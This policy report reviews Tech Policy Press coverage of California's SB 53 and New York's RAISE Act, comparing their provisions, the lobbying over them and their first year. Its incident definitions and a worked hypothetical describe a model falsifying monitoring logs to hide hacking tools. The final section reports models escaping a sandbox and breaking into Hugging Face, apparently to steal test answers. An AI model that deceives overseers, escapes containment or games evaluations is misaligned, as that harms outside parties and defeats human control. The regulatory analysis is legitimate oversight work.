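# Tech Policy Press on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

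## What did Tech Policy Press publish on the bills that followed SB 1047?

In 2025 the legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. A narrower amended text followed in March 2026. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

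Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, covered SB 53 much more than the RAISE Act. It published a news explainer and a critical essay on SB 53, and included passages on the bill in several other pieces. Its coverage of the RAISE Act up to early 2026 appears to have been a few sentences in one monthly roundup.

### The publication and its editor

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press and at first largely funded it themselves, with some small individual donations. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and Jones chairs the board. The site's *About Us* page lists its 2025 funders as Reset.tech, the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations, the Omidyar Network and the search company DuckDuckGo. No developer of frontier models is on the list. The editors state that donors have no say over content, and that they sometimes publish people whose organizations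 share a funder with the site.

Hendrix came from the business side of the media. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Justin Hendrix*, he worked at The Economist for more than a decade, directed NYC Media Lab and has taught at New York University's engineering school. He also writes news for the site and hosts many of its podcast episodes.

The site labels its pieces by type, and the labels are a fair guide to whose views the pieces present. On these bills, a staff reporter wrote the News coverage. The Analysis pieces were a list of bills by a fellow and a monthly roundup, which the managing editor wrote with staff of Freedman Consulting, a firm that works for foundations and nonprofits. Perspective pieces are arguments by outside contributors, some of whom were campaigning for the bills they discussed. Podcasts mostly present the guests' own views. A standing notice attributes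 all opinions to their authors, so a contributor's complaint about SB 53 does not represent the view of Hendrix or the publication.

### Frontier models, computing thresholds and preemption

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because legislators need a more precise test, SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model that uses a trillion parameters on every token would therefore exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

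Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the number before release. But it measures danger only indirectly, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The threshold also exempts small companies. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a cosponsor of SB 53, told Fortune (2025) that training on this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any tiny startup could pay.

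Tech Policy Press gave a good deal of attention to the threat that federal law would preempt, or override, state AI laws, and much less to the laws themselves. Congress can preempt state laws by replacing them with a national rule or by simply forbidding states to act. In June 2025 it came close to forbidding state and local AI laws for ten years, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the proposed moratorium from a budget bill. Any state AI law passed that year faced the threat of preemption.

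### From SB 1047 to the new bills

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, the original version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and make a "positive safety determination" that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, point out that companies would have been liable only for mass casualties or for damage of roughly $500 million or more, a modest standard compared with those in other industries. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation, as Broad-Cavanagh noted after the veto in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*.

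Opinion on SB 1047 cut across the divide between industry and its critics. Hendrix (2024) raised this with two reporters in *What's Going On In California?*, a podcast episode from three weeks before the veto. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research lab, a critic of the big companies, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, both thought the bill focused too much on catastrophe. One of the guests, Khari Johnson of the news site CalMatters, had found that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones could agree on two of its elements, testing before deployment and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protection, but in place of the testing it requires companies to publish how they check for catastrophic risk.

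Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, writing that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by regulating only the most advanced models. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the most advanced models. SB 53 imposes much lighter duties, but the range of models it covers is hardly wider, so scope was probably not his only reason for the veto. None of the Tech Policy Press pieces on SB 53 discusses this.

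Newsom's other reason has held up better. He wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, but that it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He convened a group of researchers, the Joint California AI Policy Working Group, to supply the evidence. The advocacy group TCAI welcomed the draft report in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, which highlighted four recommendations: transparency, outside verification of companies' own assessments, whistleblower protection and the reporting of adverse events. In the final version, published in June 2025, the researchers called for "targeted interventions" and took no position on any particular bill. They favored what they called evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that reveal how AI systems behave so that later rules can build on that information.

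Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 (Lima-Strong gives January in one place and February in another). When Mehta Stein and Harris described the bill that June, they named two elements kept from SB 1047, whistleblower protections and steps toward CalCompute, a public computing cluster. They did not mention published safety plans. After the final report, according to Lima-Strong, Wiener's office revised the bill to "more closely align" with the recommendations, and the legislature passed it in September. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* traces how a requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, was removed before the bill was final. The researchers' motto had been "trust but verify", and without the audits, verification depended mostly on whistleblowers and incident reports.

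New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, on June 12, 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, a test that AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN 57* traces to the vetoed bill, and it required developers to hold back unreasonably risky models. The act was later amended, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the amended version as harmonizing directly with SB 53, which it calls the first US law on frontier AI.

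### The explainer and the essays

The liability essay by Mehta Stein and Harris, published on June 23, 2025, was the first piece to mention SB 53 after the working group reported. It is about what the researchers left out, and it mentions SB 53 in only one sentence. Mehta Stein founded the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy project that Harris advises, and both state that they support the bill.

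Lima-Strong's explainer of September 30, the day after the signing, is the site's fullest account of either law. It covers the bill's history, main provisions and reception. The reactions come from public statements and, for two of the companies, from Politico. A week earlier, Lima-Strong had investigated two bills about companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong interviewed one bill's author and traced lobbyists' spending, with a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. SB 53 seems to have had no such investigation.

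Two pieces appeared on October 15. Mithani (2025), in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, covered 23 bills, 18 signed and five vetoed. Mithani spends four sentences on SB 53 and describes it as a more limited version of the bill Newsom had rejected. The list is most valuable for showing what else Newsom signed and vetoed that year. He signed AB 316, which stops a defendant in a civil case from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This supplies a small part of the liability law that Mehta Stein and Harris had complained in June was missing. He vetoed a bill to make data centers disclose their water use because the state did not yet understand the "full impact" of such a rule. This repeats the argument over SB 1047 that evidence should come before regulation.

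Mithani wrote that SB 53 protects employees at large AI organizations. In a piece published the same day, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) showed that the protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin's is the only essay on the site entirely about SB 53.

Two days later, Liebert and Harris (2025) surveyed the whole legislative session in *California Is Getting its ‘AI Act’ Together* and gave SB 53 two approving sentences. This is the same Harris who wrote in June, and Liebert directs the same advocacy project, so two of the three Perspective pieces that touch SB 53 come from one organization.

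### The monthly roundups

The roundups, where a regular reader would expect to find both bills, have patchy coverage of them. *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covered the Supreme Court, cybersecurity and the moratorium on state AI laws at length, but did not mention that New York had just passed such a law or that California's working group had reported. *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), published two days after Newsom signed SB 53, did not mention the signing. Its list of new bills includes a "RAISE Act of 2025", which could mislead anyone searching the archive because it is a federal bill about AI standards in schools.

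*October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) finally made SB 53 its lead story. Most of the reactions it reported had already appeared in Lima-Strong's explainer. It added one from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who thought the bill was imperfect but agreed with its approach to transparency and testing.

*November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) mentions the RAISE Act because an industry-funded super PAC had begun a campaign to defeat Bores, and it describes what the bill would do in one sentence. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) leads with President Trump's executive order against state AI laws and does not mention the signing. *January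 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) includes neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act among its news items.

| Date | Author | Type | Space for the two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 23, 2025 | Mehta Stein and Harris | Perspective | One sentence on SB 53 |
| July 1, 2025 | Lau and colleagues | Analysis | None |
| September 30, 2025 | Lima-Strong | News | Whole article on SB 53 |
| October 1, 2025 | Lau and colleagues | Analysis | None |
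| October 15, 2025 | Mithani | Analysis | Four sentences on SB 53 |
| October 15, 2025 | Luskin | Perspective | Whole essay on SB 53's whistleblower section |
| October 17, 2025 | Liebert and Harris | Perspective | Two sentences on SB 53 |
| October 31, 2025 | Lau and colleagues | Analysis | SB 53 in the lead story |
| December 3, 2025 | Lau and colleagues | Analysis | RAISE Act, in a story on super PACs |
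| January 7, 2026 | Lau and colleagues | Analysis | None |

The format explains part of this. Lau and colleagues sort their short items under the executive branch, Congress, civil society, industry and the courts, and they list only bills from the US House and Senate, so a state law has no natural place there. They led with California in October because, as they wrote, a federal government shutdown had moved the focus away from Washington.

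### Hendrix's own work

Hendrix seems to have written or recorded nothing specifically about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The best evidence is the reading lists at the end of the roundups' main stories, which usually include the site's own articles. They credit Hendrix with two reports on the moratorium and a critical look at the executive order, which may well mention state laws in passing. October's list for California has one item by Hendrix, the podcast *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025), which is about the chatbot bills. November's list for the RAISE story has only articles from the New York Times and Forbes. The lists are incomplete (October's omits Luskin), so they make it likely, but not certain, that Hendrix produced nothing specifically on either bill.

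In July 2025 Lima-Strong also hosted Tech Policy Press' *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (2025), a half-hour conversation with Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both fit the episode's subject, but the show notes mention neither.

Kevin Frazier interviewed Wiener for the legal publication Lawfare in October 2025. In Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed the New York campaign after Bores had lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Tech Policy Press does not seem to have interviewed either lawmaker about these laws on its podcast.

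## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require?

SB 53 relies on disclosure. It does not require developers to get approval for a frontier model or meet a fixed safety standard. Lima-Strong's explainer conveys this well, and most of what it covers matches the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). But the explainer omits the developers' own duty to report incidents, the ban on false statements and the penalties, without which the law would be close to voluntary.

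### Who is covered, and for which risks

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, a threshold Lima-Strong mentions without giving the figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good outputs), so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it as its developer continues to train it.

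Under SB 53, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The statute applies "large" to the company, although the explainer describes the law as one for developers of "large frontier" models. Smaller frontier developers have duties too. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the late changes that narrowed the bill, including one that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

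Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which Lima-Strong uses without defining. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. "Work" here covers developing, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

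- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), from lawful activity of the federal government, and from software combinations in which the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

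This is narrower than it looks from the casualty figures. A model that helped with a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but not in a single incident. An attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside the second item if a criminal directed the model step by step, because a human was supervising. Discrimination, misinformation and harm to individual chatbot users are not covered at all.

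### What developers must publish

Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe how the company:

- takes account of national, international and industry standards;
- decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous;
- reduces the risks it finds;
- reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
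- uses outside assessors;
- keeps the framework up to date;
- secures the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure that its staff follow the framework;
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law does not specify what the answers should be. Developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company could apparently comply by writing that it uses no outside assessors. But it must follow its own framework, and the state can punish it if it doesn't. This gives published promises some legal force, but also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. A company can also change its framework if it publishes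 the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

A separate transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can use a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model, as the report. The statute requires large developers to report steps they have already taken, a firmer requirement than Lima-Strong suggests in describing the reports as explaining how companies "plan to uphold" the framework.

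Developers may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### What developers must tell the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Lima-Strong quotes the duty as covering "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk", which leaves out the limit to internal use. SB 53 requires transparency reports only for deployed models, meaning those that outsiders can use. For a model that a company keeps for itself, the confidential summaries are therefore the only regular risk reports the law requires.

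The explainer mentions that members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, but not that every frontier developer, large or small, must report them within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. From January 1, 2027, it must send the legislature and governor an anonymized summary each year, and must not publish anything about individual cases.

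Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

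Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report if the thief had not yet used them. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Such gaps are to be expected when the definitions depend so heavily on deaths and injuries.

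### False statements, fines and CalCompute

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

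SB 53 requires a 14-member consortium to design a framework for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and then disband. This work depends on the legislature funding it. The act does not require California to build the cluster, although Lima-Strong writes that the consortium will develop it.

The explainer doesn't give a starting date for these requirements. *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), published two days later by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the date as January 1, 2026.

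### The RAISE Act as passed

The bill that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 would have regulated what developers do as well as what they disclose. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of the kinds listed in SB 53 or through serious crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The ban would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance.

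New York's bill had no revenue test. It used California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the computing for the final training run also had to cost more than $100 million at market prices. A developer counted as large once it had trained one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Since computing tends to get cheaper, a cost test like this exempts more models over time. But the bill closed a loophole in SB 53 by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and can obtain similar abilities with much less computation.

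Large developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, give state officials a nearly unredacted copy on request, and keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency services division. Reportable incidents included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. An incident counted even if no one was hurt, as long as it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a violation.

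According to the November 2025 roundup by Lau and colleagues, AI firms would have to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and could not release "high-risk models". The first two points are fair, although some reportable incidents would have been near misses. The third is misleading. The roundup puts "high-risk models" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the bill, and it suggests a banned category of models. The bill would have prohibited deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk, which depends on the safeguards as well as the model. A developer could have released a very capable model after reducing the risk to a reasonable level. "High-risk" also has an established meaning in other AI laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, where it covers uses like hiring.

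### How the New York law changed

Lau and colleagues published that description on December 3. Sixteen days later, Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators replace its main provisions. New York governors often sign bills this way, after legislators agree to pass "chapter amendments" in the next session. In a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had opened negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators bargained some stricter measures back in.

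According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and completed its passage on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The stricter June text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which the law firm Alston & Bird calculated as March 19. It therefore seems to have been technically in force for eight days, though this probably made no practical difference because the legislature had already passed the replacement. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53.

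The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. It also drops the $100 million cost test, the distillation clause, the repeatable test records, the attorney general's power to seek a court order, and most of the near misses that developers would have had to report. A small model distilled from a frontier model now falls outside both states' laws unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

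New York replaced these provisions with California's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, copied nearly word for word. It also copied the ten-part framework, the two levels of transparency report, the regular summaries on internal use, the 24-hour rule and the ban on false statements. This widened the law in one respect by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50. SB 53's whistleblower section has no counterpart in either New York text.

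Some of New York's provisions are still stricter than California's. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That may be well before the developer is sure. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Both states fine only large developers, up to $1 million for a first violation, but New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later ones.

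New York's biggest addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including ones that require further safety disclosures, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration ahead of the January 1 deadline.

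The New York office's rulemaking power may matter more than the deadline or the fines. The office can demand more information from developers by regulation, while California's legislature would have to pass a new law to do so. But the office can add only reporting and publication requirements, so it could not bring back the ban on risky releases by itself.

### One incident under three texts

Suppose two developers each spend $150 million on computing to train identical models, using more than 10^26 operations each. One had $600 million in revenue the year before, and the other had $300 million. At noon on March 1, 2027, each discovers that its model, while doing ordinary programming work inside the company, has been falsifying the logs staff use to monitor it, to hide that it was building hacking tools. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident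 under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and it would have been a safety incident under the RAISE Act's June text, as a critical failure of controls.

SB 53 requires both companies to report to the Office of Emergency Services by March 16, and the amended RAISE Act requires them to report to the New York office by noon on March 4. If the companies find that the tools are about to shut down a hospital's equipment, both laws require them to alert an appropriate authority by noon on March 2. The RAISE Act's June text had no 24-hour rule, so its deadline would have been noon on March 4 in either case.

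| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan, $600 million developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published safety plan, $300 million developer | No | Yes | No |
| Report on each new model, $600 million developer | Full | None | Full |
| Report on each new model, $300 million developer | Basic | None | Basic |
| Regular summaries on internal use | $600 million developer only | Neither | $600 million developer only |
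| Disclosure statement and fees | Neither | Neither | $600 million developer only |
| Incident report, both developers | March 16 | March 4, noon | March 4, noon |
| Alert if lives are in imminent danger, both developers | March 2, noon | No separate rule | March 2, noon |
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report, $600 million developer | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report, $300 million developer | None | $10 million | None |

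The amendment changed much more for the smaller company than for the larger one. The June text would have treated the two alike, because they had trained the same model at the same cost. Under the current laws, the smaller company, with $300 million in revenue, must publish a basic report, avoid false statements and report the incident on time, but neither act provides a fine if it does none of these things, even though its model is as dangerous as the larger company's.

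## Who lobbied over the bills, and what has become of the laws?

The best-known AI developers mostly accepted SB 53. Trade groups and venture capitalists fought it, and then fought the RAISE Act harder. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under it. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers that July, state officials concluded that the law did not require a report. The RAISE Act as amended takes effect on January 1, 2027.

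### Company positions on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the weeks before Newsom signed it. After the signing, Lima-Strong reported, Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI was pleased that it created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". Neither had openly championed the bill. Two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, had urged Newsom to veto it. Their members include some of the three developers.

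Anthropic also tried to shape the bill it endorsed. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated lobbying in both states, reported in early 2026 that Anthropic spent $200,000 on this, according to California lobbying records. The figure does not show which changes Anthropic wanted.

Lima-Strong quotes Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode, who called the law a win for California and the AI industry. The explainer doesn't mention that Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors. A floor analysis by the California Legislature lists it alongside Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

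Opponents argued that SB 53 would hurt startups. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, conceded that the law included "some thoughtful provisions" for them, but said that regulating how AI is developed risked squeezing them out, slowing innovation and entrenching the biggest companies. The firm wants the federal government to govern AI development and the states to police harmful uses such as fraud, as Lau and colleagues noted in the December 2025 roundup. On that view, even a light state requirement for safety plans goes too far.

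The startup argument is weak against SB 53 as enacted, because the computing threshold exempts nearly all startups and the revenue test exempts the rest from most of the duties. A basic report costs very little compared with the training run that triggers it. The argument is stronger as a prediction, because more small companies will cross the fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and legislators may add duties later.

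Companies also objected to conflicting state rules. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so the strictest state could in effect set national policy. This worry is reasonable, but legislators have since reduced the conflict by copying one another. California, New York and Illinois now define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

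Opponents also said that state laws would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Under SB 53 a company can release any model as long as it publishes the required documents, so the delay should be small. The argument was stronger against the RAISE Act as passed, which could have stopped a release, though only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

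Because a New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, opponents of the RAISE Act had six months to lobby Governor Hochul after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, asked her to veto it. The Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and any demonstrated urgency. Tech:NYC, which represents New York City technology companies, also lobbied against it.

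The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, appealed to voters to oppose the RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites state records showing that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One contract included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" through petitions and social media. The network had also spent more than $100,000 since June on digital ads against the act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times by early October, and some of its Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor.

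Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill, and that some groups gave substantive comments. He said that venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits and were now spending money to defeat the bill. The network did not respond to Transformer's requests for comment.

The largest opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to the November 2025 roundup by Lau and colleagues, the group had raised over $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and others. That month it began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress, and made him the first target of a planned national effort. It called the RAISE Act an example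 of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. Bores replied that the industry saw him as the "biggest threat" in Congress to its desire for "unbridled AI".

Meta also started two super PACs, one of them specifically for California. On the other side, former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, set out to raise $50 million for candidates who favor AI safeguards. Although the White House shared the industry's dislike of state AI laws, it called the launch of Leading the Future a "slap in the face".

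Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Bores lost the June Democratic primary to a fellow assemblymember, Micah Lasher, even though the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, had spent $250,000 to support him. They do not say why he lost, and a single defeat is poor evidence that money decided the race. The defeat could still make other legislators more cautious about sponsoring AI bills.

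### What lobbying changed in the two texts

The evidence that industry influenced the text is stronger for New York's RAISE Act than for California's SB 53. Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on following SB 53 and that the bill's sponsors had failed to change its position. He also described heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Axios reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. On the day Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

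The industry asked for California's text and Governor Hochul insisted on it, but it is harder to establish whether she did so because the industry asked. She had her own reasons, including the vagueness she complained of in her signing memorandum, and she presented the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. San Francisco Public Press calculates that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match the original by about 95 percent, which confirms the source of the wording but not who persuaded her to use it.

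The fundraising is even weaker evidence. Both sides were raising money for Hochul while she decided, so donations alone cannot explain her decision. San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reports that she raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser for her on October 3, which brought in nearly $250,000 from a crowd that included AI experts and software engineers. The investigation also describes Leading the Future as a donor to her campaign, without giving an amount. Super PACs are not allowed to give to candidates, so that money probably came from its backers.

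In California, the evidence that lobbying weakened SB 53 is mostly its timing. Lobbyists complained to Wiener about early drafts, and late amendments then cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed the audits. San Francisco Public Press asked for records of contacts between Wiener's office and the industry. Wiener did not respond, and officials in the legislature refused to release them under an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence, so it is not known who asked for which cut. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked with Governor Newsom on a bill "that he would sign". Newsom had vetoed the previous one, so Wiener had reason to soften the bill even without further lobbying.

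### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached that risk level and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

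This is a foreseeable problem with a law that lets companies write the rules they must follow. A company that words its framework vaguely has room to argue that it complied, and SB 53 excuses statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general does not appear to have acted on the allegation.

Companies can also lower their own standards. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework in this way if it publishes the new version with a justification. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

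She was speaking at a hearing about the most serious incident since SB 53 took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting it to the outside and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

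At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why this was at least arguable. The hack caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so it could qualify only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the evidence of deception was unclear and the increased risk would be the hardest part to show. The law excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

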